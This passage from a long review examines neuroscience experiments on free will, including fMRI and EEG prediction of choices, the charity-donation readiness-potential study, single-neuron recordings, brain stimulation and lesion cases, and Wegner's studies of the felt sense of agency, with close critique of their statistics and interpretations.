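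Soon and colleagues also tried to predict when people would decide. Activity in the SMA and pre-SMA predicted this about 5 seconds ahead, while activity in the frontopolar and parietal regions did so only just before the decision. The brain may therefore prepare which button to press and when to press it partly in different places. But the eight participants who later timed the two decisions in separate trials reported no reliable difference between them, placing the choice of button 962 milliseconds before the press and the choice of moment 866 milliseconds before it.

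### What 60 per cent means

The predictions from brain scans of which button people would press were often wrong. *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013) puts their accuracy at up to around 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. At 60 per cent, about 40 of every 100 predictions would be wrong, ten fewer than with guessing.

Even that overstates how well anyone could have predicted a single press, because the classifier sorted averages rather than individual presses. Each run gave one average for all the left presses and one for all the right presses, which made 20 averages per person. An accuracy of 60 per cent means getting 12 of the 20 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. No individual's result would be convincing on its own, so the evidence comes from the agreement across 12 people.

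Each average combined five or six presses, which reduced the noise. If the noise was independent from press to press, a classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time on these averages would be right only about 54 per cent on single presses.

A figure like this has two possible explanations. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an unconscious process that has already "decided" while the person still thinks the choice is open. On this account, the brain settles on a button every time, and the predictions fail because the scanner picks up the choice only faintly. Alternatively, the early activity might only make one button somewhat more likely, leaving the choice open until the last moment, just as a coin bent to land heads 60 times in 100 can still land tails on any toss. Predictions from even a perfect scanner would then often be wrong.

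Accuracy alone can't distinguish these readings. An experimenter would have to intervene, for instance by waiting a few seconds after the early activity appeared and then offering people a small reward for pressing one of the buttons. If they could switch as easily as usual, the activity had not committed them. When the study came out, John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, said in a press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that they did not know where the final decision was made or whether people could still reverse one that these areas had prepared.

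The same laboratory repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, scanned only the frontopolar cortex and analysed data from 11 people. They could predict the choice from about 7.5 seconds before the decision, and their accuracy peaked at 57 per cent just before it. In questionnaires afterwards, participants said they had decided spontaneously and had rarely waited to act after deciding.

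The patterns also became steadier and more informative as the decision approached, which fits a growing bias better than a choice that was complete from the start. But in the 2008 experiment, the information in one frontopolar area seemed to peak at the earliest point, and the most informative area in the repetition was on the opposite side of the brain. Both experiments found some early information, but their results match less well on where it is and how it develops.

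EEG has not shown the same early information. Jeay-Bizot (2023) reported on people who waited until the last possible moment to choose what to do. A slow build-up in the EEG began a second or more before they pressed a button, but the EEG did not predict their choice above chance until very close to the movement. EEG might miss a fine pattern that fMRI can detect, so this result doesn't refute the fMRI findings. It does show that a brain can seem to be preparing for action well before any recording shows what the person will do.

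### Predicting a choice from the last one

When people are asked to choose freely, they switch between options more often than they would if they chose at random. Zhang, Hughes and Rowe (2012) describe a general tendency to avoid repeating the previous action in *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*. Soon and colleagues had checked for this by counting how often people chose the same button several times in a row, and the counts looked roughly random.

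Allefeld and colleagues got a different answer with a more sensitive check. They reanalysed the choices from 2008 and those from a later experiment in which 17 people chose freely whether to add or subtract numbers. They predicted each choice from the one before it, using whichever choice had most often come next in that person's other runs. These predictions were right 64 per cent of the time for buttons and 62 per cent for arithmetic. In the button experiment, people switched buttons about 65 per cent of the time, so anyone who had noted the last press could predict the next one about as accurately as the brain scans did.

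Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because theirs refer to single choices and those from the scans refer to averages. A more important concern is that the scans may have been picking up the previous choice. If people tend to alternate, most left presses follow right presses, so any lasting trace of one press would help a classifier predict the next.

The predictive information is unlikely to be simply left over from the previous trial. It appeared about 12 seconds after that trial ended and then grew, whereas a leftover signal should be strongest at first and then fade. But a habit of alternating could still influence the brain each time a person gets ready to choose. Bode and colleagues accept that successive choices may be linked in this way, but reply that the choice would still be predictable before the person was aware of it.

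That is true, but it makes the finding much less surprising, because a habit of alternating between buttons can make one more likely without determining the choice.

### Choosing a charity

Neither button in these experiments was better than the other, so participants had no reason to choose against an early bias. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with deliberate ones, which people make for reasons and which have consequences.

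They recruited 20 people active in social causes and analysed data from 18. Each person first rated 50 real charities from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support them with $1,000. They then saw pairs of causes on a screen and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate blocks, the charity they chose could win the money. In arbitrary blocks, the two charities would share any prize equally, so it made no difference which key they pressed. Each person made 360 choices, half of each kind.

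The donations were real, but lotteries decided which choice would count. One choice from each of 40 blocks went into a draw for $20, and the winner joined a final draw among the 20 participants for $1,000. If every draw was even, any single choice had a 1 in 7,200 chance of directing the large donation. The stakes were far below those of choosing a job, though people evidently took the deliberate choices seriously:

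| | Arbitrary | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 0.99 s | 2.33 s |
| Average time for easy and hard pairs | 0.98 s and 1.00 s | 2.13 s and 2.52 s |
| Chose the charity they had rated higher | 52% | 91% |
| People whose EEG sloped reliably downwards in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

A clear RP came before the arbitrary choices. The voltage before deliberate choices was not reliably different from zero, and its average slope was about a seventh as steep. The evidence that deliberate choices had no RP at all is weaker. The Bayes factors in the main analysis were 0.47 and 0.97, which is inconclusive. With a baseline closer to the press, the data were about three times as likely if there was no RP as if there was one. Since five people did show a downward slope, it is fair to say that deliberate choices had little or no RP.

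The LRP, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same in both conditions. People must prepare a finger to press a key whatever their reasons, so the missing RP is evidence against the idea that the RP is simply the brain getting ready to move. It is also evidence against treating the RP as a general sign of an unconscious decision.

### Two races in the brain

Maoz and colleagues explain the difference by extending the stochastic accumulator model. In their model, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines the choice. Accumulators in the SMA settle arbitrary choices, while those in an unspecified "Region X" settle deliberate ones.

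In an easy deliberate choice, the preferred charity's accumulator gets a push of 0.23 and the other gets 0.06, with a leak of 0.52. Without noise, they would level off at

*0.23/0.52 = 0.44 and 0.06/0.52 = 0.12*

Only the first is above 0.3, and it would reach that level after about 2.2 seconds, close to the average time people took. The person's preference therefore determines both the choice and roughly when they make it. In an arbitrary choice, the pushes are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise is nearly three times as large. Either option could win, and the noise usually carries one of them over the threshold in about a second.

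The electrode at the top of the head picks up mainly the SMA. Before arbitrary choices, it records activity in the accumulators that trigger the movement, so averaging produces an RP. During deliberate choices, activity in the SMA still drifts, but Region X determines when the drift stops. That activity may be at any level by then, so the average shows only a slight slope.

The model fits the response times and choices well, and it accounts for the faint slope that remained. But Maoz and colleagues built the main difference into the model by removing the SMA's threshold in deliberate choices. The simulations show that two separate mechanisms could produce these recordings, but they are not independent evidence that the brain has two. Maoz and colleagues do not claim that only their model would work.

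### Objections to the charity experiment

Deliberate choices took more than twice as long, which could affect the average. Maoz and colleagues therefore compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. The RPs still differed, and the remaining gap in timing of about a quarter of a second (1.63 seconds against 1.40) is probably too small to explain why.

Difficulty is harder to rule out, because deliberate choices require people to compare two charities and remember what they think of each. Maoz and colleagues gave surprise memory tests to make sure that people read the names in both conditions, but reading a name takes less thought than evaluating a charity. The RP did not clearly depend on whether a deliberate choice was easy or hard, which is somewhat reassuring, but even an easy choice between charities requires more thought than pressing a key arbitrarily.

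People also knew which kind of block they were in, so in an arbitrary block they could pick a hand before the names appeared. In a deliberate block, they first had to see which charity was on which side. This head start might explain some of the difference in the RP.

The experiment removes one argument that decisions are unconscious, but it does not show that consciousness causes deliberate choices. As Maoz and colleagues say, that does not follow even if the RP is completely absent before such choices. They did not ask when people became aware of deciding, and they expect deliberate choices to have other precursors in the brain, perhaps in areas that represent value.

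### Free and forced choices

A more recent experiment found much less difference between two kinds of choice. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, asked 49 adults to collect balloons for a party. In free trials, people chose one of a balloon's two colours. In forced trials, the balloon had only one colour, which they had to accept. Everyone pressed the same key with the right middle finger once they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards, so the choice of colour was separate from the choice of movement.

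People took 1.10 seconds on average in free trials and 0.86 in forced ones. The main signal of interest was the centro-parietal positivity (CPP), a positive voltage towards the back of the head that builds up while people judge what they are seeing. If such a signal reflects evidence accumulating to a threshold, it should rise more steeply before fast responses and reach about the same height before fast and slow ones. The CPP did both in free and forced trials. The weakening of rhythms over the motor cortex broadly followed the same pattern. The slow negative voltage over the left motor cortex showed it less clearly, and Fong and colleagues suggest this voltage reflects a late stage of preparing the hand.

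None of the three signals differed reliably between free and forced choices just before the press. The motor rhythms differed about half to three quarters of a second beforehand, probably because free choices took longer. The similarity just before the press is good evidence that the two kinds of choice have something in common, but failing to find a difference does not prove that they are the same. Forced trials also required people to identify a colour, so both conditions included a judgement about what was on the screen. As with the RP, the average signal may climb gradually even if the signals in single trials do not.

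Fong and colleagues take their results to suggest that free choices form gradually, much as perceptual judgements do. If so, a choice may have no sharp beginning for a person to notice, and the feeling of deciding might come when this gradual process ends. But their experiment can't test this, because the key press was the only measure of when people had decided.

The findings also complicate the interpretation of the charity experiment. Fong and colleagues note that the electrode used to measure the RP can also pick up the nearby CPP. Because the CPP is positive and the RP negative, a strong CPP during deliberate choices could partly cancel out a real RP. They also cite earlier studies in which the RP was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. The finding that no RP precedes choices that matter therefore needs to be replicated, preferably with methods that separate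 the two signals.

### From pressing buttons to having reasons

Haynes acknowledged, in a remark quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment* (2010), that decisions about which house to buy or which job to take are hard to implement in a brain scanner. The difficulty is partly practical, since researchers need people to repeat a choice many times. These decisions also differ from choosing between two buttons because people usually have reasons for them. A slight bias may be enough to settle a choice when people have no reason to prefer either option, but it may make no difference when they have a good reason.

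The charity experiment shows how little such a bias can affect some choices. The computer placed the charities on the left or right at random, so brain activity before the names appeared could not have revealed which key a person would need. In easy deliberate choices, people picked the charity they had rated higher 99 per cent of the time, so an early leaning towards one hand can have overturned very few of them. It could have overturned more of the hard choices, 17 per cent of which went against the earlier ratings.

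Those ratings also predicted deliberate choices far better than the scans had predicted button presses, and much further in advance. Yet few people would conclude that the participants had not really chosen, because the ratings reflected what the participants cared about. Early prediction is more troubling when it is based on something the person would not recognise as a reason, such as a bias towards the left button.

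One could reply that deliberation also depends on unconscious steps. A person considering a job offer does not decide which thoughts occur to them, such as the length of the commute. *How We Choose One over Another* describes an experiment in which people judged how approachable faces looked. The researchers could predict the judgements from brain responses they considered most likely pre-conscious. Such steps may even be necessary for choosing well. National Geographic's *Unconscious brain activity shapes our decisions* mentions a gambling experiment in which people with damage to certain brain areas showed no sign of unconscious preparation and made worse decisions.

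This reply is right that deliberate choices do not begin in consciousness, but conscious thought may still contribute to them. The thought about the commute arrives unbidden, but the person may then look up the train times and turn the job down. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) points out that how far the unconscious part threatens a person's freedom also depends on what counts as the person. Something else prepared the choice if "we" means only the conscious self, but we prepared it ourselves if "we" means the whole mind.

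None of these experiments tested whether conscious thought affected what people chose. Researchers could test this by showing a damaging fact about a charity clearly to some participants and too briefly for others to notice. If both groups rejected the charity equally often, consciously considering the fact would seem to have made little difference.

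## Recording, stimulation and injury inside the human brain

Apart from the work in mice, all the recordings described so far came from outside the skull. Electrodes inside the brain can record individual nerve cells, without the noise that hides an RP in a single trial. Surgeons can also pass a current through these electrodes and ask what the patient feels. This tests whether activity in an area can cause an urge to move, which a recording alone can't show.

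The people in these electrode experiments have severe epilepsy, brain tumours or paralysis, and their doctors put the electrodes where treatment requires them. The samples are therefore small, and the electrodes cover only part of each brain. If neurons in one area become active early, neurons in an area without electrodes may have become active even earlier. Illness and medication may also have changed how these patients' brains prepare movements.

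### Single neurons before the reported urge

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, studied 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in the brain for 7 to 10 days so that doctors could find where their seizures began. During that time, the patients did Libet's task on a laptop, pressing a key as the movement. The average W was 193 milliseconds before the key press, or about 100 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

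The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons that the researchers could not separate. Of these, 760 were in the SMA, the pre-SMA and the nearby anterior cingulate cortex. In the last 400 milliseconds before W, 128 of the 760 (17 per cent) fired at a different rate from earlier in the trial. Slightly more of them slowed down than sped up. One neuron in the pre-SMA went from about 4 spikes a second to 12, starting about 700 milliseconds before W. In the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, only 8 per cent of units changed, about the same as when the researchers randomised the firing.

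In the last 1.5 seconds or so before W, more and more neurons changed their firing. That figure partly reflects the choice of baseline, which ran from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before W, so no change could count as starting earlier. When Fried and colleagues used a baseline from 5 to 4 seconds before W, they found many neurons that had changed their firing several seconds before W.

They also trained a classifier to tell firing at a given moment from firing at the start of the baseline, where guessing would be right half the time:

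| Units used | Time before W | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 37, recorded together in one session | 500 ms | 73% |
| 512, pooled from different patients | 500 ms | nearly 90% |
| 512, pooled from different patients | 1,000 ms | over 70% |
| 256 from the SMA and pre-SMA, pooled | 700 ms | over 80% |

Fried and colleagues got the higher figures by lining up recordings from different people at W and treating the neurons as if they had fired together, so those figures don't describe what could be predicted from one person's brain. The 73 per cent figure is more realistic. All four figures compare a later part of the trial with an earlier one, so they share the baseline problem that affects many scalp studies. Because every trial ended in a key press, they also don't show how often the same firing occurs without one.

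The researchers also used a classifier to estimate W. Its estimates were on average 152 milliseconds earlier than the patients' reports, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds, so its error was often larger than the interval between W and the key press.

The experiment can't separate activity in these neurons that contributes to the feeling of an urge from activity that prepares the movement, because people pressed the key so soon after feeling the urge. The moment when the neurons' firing changed correlated about equally with W (0.48) and with the key press (0.49). Three more patients chose which hand to use as well as when to move, and the firing predicted their choice of hand better than chance. At least some of the activity therefore seems to prepare a particular movement.

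The recordings confirm Libet's order of events with a much better signal. Fried and colleagues calculated that errors of up to about 200 milliseconds in W would hardly change the number of neurons that responded before it. But the result fits the late-decision account as well as the early one. Fried and colleagues suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing crosses a threshold, and they found both gradual and abrupt changes in individual trials.

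### Intending without moving, and moving without intending

A healthy person who intends to move now usually moves a fraction of a second later, so the intention is hard to study by itself. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) separated intention from movement by studying a 27-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord eight years earlier and could no longer move his fingers.

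A grid of 96 electrodes recorded activity in the hand area of the participant's primary motor cortex. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles, and the hand closed around a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could also close his hand when he had not intended it, leave it still when he had, or omit the tone. After each trial, he used a clock like Libet's to report the time of his intention, the movement or the tone.

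| What happened in the trial | Reported intention | Reported movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| Movement and tone, without intention | – | 355 ms before |
| Intention and tone, without movement | 796 ms before | – |

All these times are measured from the moment the hand moved, or would have moved. He placed the intention and the movement 71 milliseconds apart when they occurred together, but his reports of them were 441 milliseconds apart (796 − 355) when each occurred without the other. Noel and colleagues see this as a new form of intentional binding, which makes healthy people judge an action and its effect as closer together in time.

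It also suggests that he worked out the time of his intention partly from what happened next. When his hand failed to close, he reported the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than usual, even though he had formed it before the failure. Delayed beeps and magnetic pulses have produced only much smaller shifts. However, trials of each kind came in blocks, so he could have learned that his hand would stay still and paid more attention to the intention.

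In the trials with an intention but no movement, average firing in the motor cortex rose clearly above its baseline 14 milliseconds after the reported intention. To test how precise this timing was, Noel and colleagues shifted the reported times at random by increasing amounts, and the rise remained robust for shifts of up to about 120 milliseconds. The firing could therefore have begun a tenth of a second before or after the man became aware of his intention.

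A more serious problem is that his reports were far too early whenever the researchers could check them. On average he placed movements 455 milliseconds before they happened and tones 512 milliseconds before. He judged the interval between the two fairly well, so Noel and colleagues trusted his relative times more. But comparing a report with the firing of neurons requires knowing when the event actually occurred. If he also placed his intentions half a second too early, he became aware of them about half a second after the firing began, and the two did not coincide. Libet used skin pulses to make a similar correction, but it was only 50 milliseconds.

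The trials in which the computer closed his hand without warning raise the same doubt. Firing rose 7 milliseconds after the time he reported for these movements, but that time was typically several hundred milliseconds before his hand moved. Neurons can't respond to an unexpected movement before it happens. Perhaps he felt the stimulation before his hand moved, or smoothing the data made the firing appear to start too early, as Noel and colleagues say it can.

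### Why late firing in one area fits early firing in another

Even if the 14-millisecond figure is right, it does not contradict the earlier activity that Fried and colleagues found. They recorded mainly from the SMA and neighbouring areas, which send signals to the primary motor cortex, so we would expect the primary motor cortex to become active later.

Averaging firing rates across neurons can also hide a change. If one neuron goes from 5 spikes a second to 8 while another drops from 5 to 2, the average stays at 5, but a classifier that uses both neurons can detect the difference. Noel and colleagues looked at the pattern across electrodes and found that intended movements differed from unintended ones 1.1 seconds before the hand closed, about half a second before the reported intention. *Preparatory encoding of diverse features of intended movement in the human motor cortex* likewise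 reports that motor cortex activity carries information about the direction, distance and speed of a movement before it starts.

Noel and colleagues speculate that activity first builds up in combinations of neurons whose effects on the muscles cancel out, then shifts to combinations that drive the muscles. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator with the clutch down speeds up the engine, but the car doesn't move until the clutch comes up. The researchers suggest that people may become aware of an intention around the time of this shift. This would fit the late-decision account, but data from a single patient with an unreliable sense of time provide little support for it.

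*Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, the abstract of a talk by Maoz, describes a system that read activity in the motor cortex in real time. The system could detect a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before the movement, at which point participants reported already being aware of their decision. This would be direct evidence against the idea that awareness comes after commitment. But the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracy of the predictions, or explain how the researchers established that people were committed. The last omission matters because people in the game with the red light could still stop at about that point.

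### Urges produced by an electric current

Before operating on people with epilepsy, surgeons often pass small currents through the surface of the brain to find out what each part does. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated 299 sites in and around the SMA in 13 patients. They raised the current in small steps while each patient named pictures. At 81 sites, the current made part of the body move. At 15 sites in four patients, it produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

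During stimulation at one site, a patient reported an "urge to move right thumb and index finger". At another site, she felt a need to do something with her right hand, and a slightly stronger current made the arm push away. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* takes such results to mean that the urge is part of real preparation for action, not a delayed display of a decision made elsewhere. On this view, a weak current starts a process that a stronger one completes.

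The urge and the movement often matched poorly, though. In the same patient, a current of 4 milliamps at one site produced an urge to move the right leg inward, but 5 milliamps rotated the right shoulder. At some other sites where stimulation produced an urge, raising the current produced no movement. A stronger current may spread to neighbouring cells, which could explain why the wrong limb moved. The urges are still good evidence that activity in or near the SMA can make people feel like moving, but they are weaker evidence that the feeling and the movement come from one process.

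These urges also seem to be rare. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients and found only two urges without movement, or 0.4 per cent of stimulations, compared with urges at 5 per cent of the sites in 1991. Fried and colleagues had warned that urges are easy to miss, because they often occur only just below the current that causes a movement, and patients may not think to mention them. But the doctors in the later study also raised the current gradually and asked patients to describe whatever they felt. Four patients accounted for all the urges in 1991, so the difference may depend on the patients or on where their electrodes were.

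The current in the 1991 experiment produced an urge, which is closer to what Libet's students usually reported than to a decision. The experiment therefore did not show that a current can produce the feeling of having decided.

### Wanting to move and believing one has moved

Stimulating the parietal cortex can produce an experience closer to an intention. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right lower parietal cortex made patients strongly want to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although electrodes detected no activity in their muscles.

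By contrast, stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies in front of the primary motor cortex, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied having moved. Desmurget and colleagues concluded that conscious intention and the awareness of moving both arise from increased parietal activity before a movement.

That is a lot to conclude from seven patients. According to the British Psychological Society, only three had stimulation in the parietal cortex, while four had it in the premotor cortex. The effect of the stronger current may not have come from the parietal cortex alone, because *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the current probably activated connected areas too. *Free will debates* argues that people might become aware of an intention through the parietal cortex even if the intention starts elsewhere. It adds that nobody tested whether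 the patients could tell the artificial intention from one of their own. If they could, the current may have produced only something resembling an ordinary intention.

The British Psychological Society's account also quotes Patrick Haggard, who says researchers still need to learn how the frontal experience differs from the parietal one. The frontal areas help produce movements, while the parietal cortex helps predict how a movement will feel. A strong enough prediction might therefore seem like the movement itself. This would explain why the patients believed they had moved, and it would mean that the feeling of moving can arise before signals arrive from the limb.

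Haggard and Elena Magno found evidence for this in healthy people. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes how they delayed a hand movement with a magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex. The pulse had little effect on when people felt they had moved, so their awareness of moving must have depended largely on something that happened before the delayed command reached the muscles.

### Stopping a movement without the patient noticing

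The premotor patients may have denied moving because the current moved their limbs without any intention on their part, so the brain had no prediction to compare with what the limb did. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020) raise this possibility in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions*. They also raise the possibility that the premotor cortex normally monitors movements and the current disrupted it.

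To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers stimulated the brain during a movement the patient intended to make. Twelve patients, all awake during surgery on the left side of the brain, kept turning a small handle with the right hand. Eight said "OK" while the movement was going well and "stop" if they noticed a problem. The other four answered a question just after the stimulation.

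Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials patients said it was still moving. The four patients who answered afterwards made the same mistake in all four of their trials. Stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, also stopped the hand, but patients noticed every time. Fornia and colleagues excluded trials in which the current interfered with speech.

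The comparison shows that the hand stopping does not by itself explain the patients' mistake. It also favours the idea that the premotor cortex helps people monitor their movements, since these patients did have an intention. But the researchers never asked for a report without stimulating, and the numbers are small. The experiment also tested whether people know what their hand is doing, not whether they know what made it move.

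In all these experiments, an electric current produced either the feeling or the movement without the other. The illusion interpretation predicts this, since it holds that the brain produces the two separately. But nearly any accurate instrument will give a false reading if someone tampers with it. A mechanic who touches the right wire can make a petrol gauge read full when the tank is empty, which shows only that the gauge has its own wiring. To show that the gauge is wrong in ordinary driving, the mechanic would have to compare it with the level in the tank.

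The site of stimulation still matters. Currents applied to the SMA, where neurons change their firing before voluntary movements, produced urges to move, while currents applied to the parietal cortex, which helps to predict the results of movements, produced wishes to move. If people worked out what they had intended only after watching themselves act, it would be hard to explain why a weak current in either area makes them want to do something they have not done.

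### Intentions after damage to the parietal cortex

Injuries can show more directly than recording or stimulation whether an area is necessary for an experience. In 2004, Angela Sirigu and colleagues had people with parietal damage do Libet's task. They could report when they started to move about as well as healthy people could, but they became aware of their intention much later than healthy people did, only shortly before the movement. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, reported both the intention and the movement normally. Sirigu and colleagues proposed that the parietal cortex predicts the coming movement, and that people become aware of their intention through this prediction.

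The result suggests that people do not infer W only from when they feel themselves move. If they did, the parietal patients should have given a normal W, because they timed the movement normally. The result fits the idea that people usually combine an earlier signal with the felt time of the movement. A patient who loses the earlier signal would then rely mainly on the movement, and so report an intention close to it.

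However, the patients still started movements on their own, so early awareness of wanting to move is not necessary for a simple voluntary movement. Libet's students had already suggested this when they reported moving without noticing any urge. The patients may still have formed an intention at the usual time and become aware of it late. Early awareness could also still matter, because a person who notices an intention sooner has more time to change their mind.

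Fried and colleagues noted in 1991 that people usually speak and move much less of their own accord after the SMA is removed, with movement reduced most on the opposite side of the body. Most recover within weeks, although many still have trouble coordinating their hands. So the SMA seems to contribute to starting movements, but other parts of the brain can take over much of its function.

### Paralysed limbs and alien hands

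Some people who are paralysed on one side of the body after a stroke insist that they can move the paralysed limb, and even that they are moving it when asked, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. Fornia and colleagues link it to damage in and around the premotor cortex, and think their stimulation produced a temporary version of it. On their account, the patient intends to raise an arm and predicts that it will rise, but the damaged brain fails to detect that it hasn't moved.

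These patients may know more than they say. When asked to open a bottle, some grip it between their legs and use their good hand, as if they knew the other hand wouldn't help. So a false report of moving does not mean that the brain has no information about the failure to move. The same caution applies to the patients in surgery, because Fornia and colleagues measured their awareness only by what they said.

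Alien hand syndrome is almost the opposite. One hand may reach for a cup or undo a button that the other has just fastened, and the patient says they did not intend it. They usually know the hand is theirs and can feel it moving, but they have no sense of agency over what it does. The syndrome can follow damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, the parietal cortex or the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

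Alien hand syndrome shows that people can make complex, apparently purposeful movements without feeling that they decided on them. In 2007, Frédéric Assal and colleagues scanned a patient with parietal damage whose left hand moved against his will. During the unwanted movements, they found activity in the primary motor cortex without the wider network, including premotor areas, that was active when he moved the hand deliberately. This is some evidence that alien movements start differently from ordinary ones. If so, it counts against the illusion reading, which holds that all actions arise as alien movements do and that healthy brains only add a feeling of having willed them.

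This is one patient, and a scanner could miss weak activity elsewhere. But the case suggests that activity in the primary motor cortex is not enough to make a person feel they intended a movement, even if the two can start at about the same time. It also suggests that the patient was right to say he had not intended the movements, because the activity that normally accompanies deliberate movements was missing.

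## Experiments that separate the feeling of agency from the action

People with alien hand syndrome act without a sense of agency because of a brain injury. Psychologists can produce milder mismatches between the feeling of agency and the action in healthy people by changing what they hear, see or believe while they act. These experiments bear most directly on the claim that the feeling is an inference about what caused an act. In most of them, participants report afterwards whether they did something or meant to do it, so the experiments test the sense of agency better than the feeling of deciding.

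### Apparent mental causation

If a woman watching a branch on a windless day repeatedly thought it was about to move, and each time it then moved, she would probably come to feel that she was moving it herself. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, use this example to argue that people are in much the same position with their own limbs. They have a thought about what an arm will do, find the arm doing it, and infer that the thought was the cause.

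On this theory, people feel that they willed an act when a thought about it comes just before it, the thought fits the act, and nothing else seems to have caused it. Each condition could fail for the woman in the park. If the branch moves before she thinks of it, she has only noticed it moving. If she thinks of the branch and a bench falls over, the thought doesn't fit what happened. And if she sees a child pulling on the branch, she will think the child moved it.

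The thought also has to come at the right time. Someone who plans to post a letter, forgets about it, and drops it in the box the next morning while thinking about lunch may not feel that they decided to post it just then. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the thought must come within about three seconds of the act, since minds tend to wander after that. They allow up to 30 seconds if short-term memory sets the limit.

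The second condition might explain why people holding a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself. Moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way, so the motion they see doesn't match anything they thought of doing.

Nahmias (2005), a philosopher who has criticised Wegner's conclusions, describes the inference in this theory as unconscious. People do not consciously reason their way to the feeling, just as they do not consciously work out how far away a chair is. In Wegner's diagram of the theory, separate unconscious processes produce the thought and the act, and those processes may or may not be connected.

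### Two people and one pointer

Wegner and Wheatley tested the timing condition with an experiment based on the Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved it together in slow circles, which steered a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds they had to stop, and each rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

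The student wore headphones and heard ten seconds of music as the signal to stop. The student also heard a word, such as "swan", which the experimenter described as a mild distraction. The partner heard secret instructions instead. On four trials, the instructions were to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. On the other trials, the partner let the student choose where to stop.

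On average, the students rated the forced stops at 52 and the stops they were free to make only slightly higher, at 56. They rated the forced stops higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the theory predicts.

The statistical evidence for the effect of timing is modest. The test gave *F*(1, 47) = 5.00, so a pattern this strong would turn up about 3 times in 100 if timing made no difference. Wegner and Wheatley left out trials in which the partner couldn't reach the toy or the cursor stopped nearer to a different one. That left ratings from only 27 to 40 students at each of the four times, and only eight students had ratings for all four.

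Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but Henk Aarts and colleagues found a similar effect in a related task, in which either the person or the computer could have stopped a moving square. People felt more responsible for the stop when they had seen the stopping position beforehand.

It is also unclear whether the students were making a mistake, because they were asked to rate what they had intended, not who had moved the mouse. If two people carry a sofa that both want by the window, and one steers it there, the other can truthfully say that they intended it to end up there. In interviews afterwards, students often said they had searched the picture for the toy they had heard named. A student who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped on it could say much the same as the second sofa carrier.

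The students may have helped with the forced stops, too. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this by measuring where students stopped when they were free to choose. On average they stopped 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from one they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. So hearing a word did not by itself make people move towards the toy. But the students still had their fingers on the board during the forced stops, and some might have felt, correctly, that they were taking part in a joint movement.

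The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that, when it is hard to tell who did something, a thought at the right moment makes people more inclined to say they meant it. This is narrower than the conclusion the experiment is famous for.

### Acting without a sense of agency

Wegner's 2002 book collects many cases in which people do something and feel that they did not. In the 1850s it was fashionable to sit around a table with one's hands on it and wait for spirits to move it. The table often moved, sometimes across the room, and the sitters were sure they weren't pushing. The physicist Michael Faraday put devices that measured force between their hands and the table, and found that their hands were moving it.

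Wegner and Valerie Fuller produced something similar in the laboratory. They asked students to rest their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top, and to answer easy questions by sensing that person's muscle movements. The other person was again working for the researchers and heard none of the questions. The students still answered correctly 87 per cent of the time, so they must have supplied the answers themselves, yet they credited the other person with 37 per cent of the influence. Wegner and Wheatley attribute this to the third condition, because the other person seemed a likely cause.

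The book also covers the opposite mistake, feeling in control of something one did not do. In 1975, Ellen Langer and Jane Roth had people predict the outcomes of a chance event. Those who happened to get many early predictions right tended to think they had some control over it. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people usually think of success when they try something, so a success matches their earlier thought. But a run of correct guesses is also some evidence of skill, and these people may not have felt anything like the sense of moving a hand.

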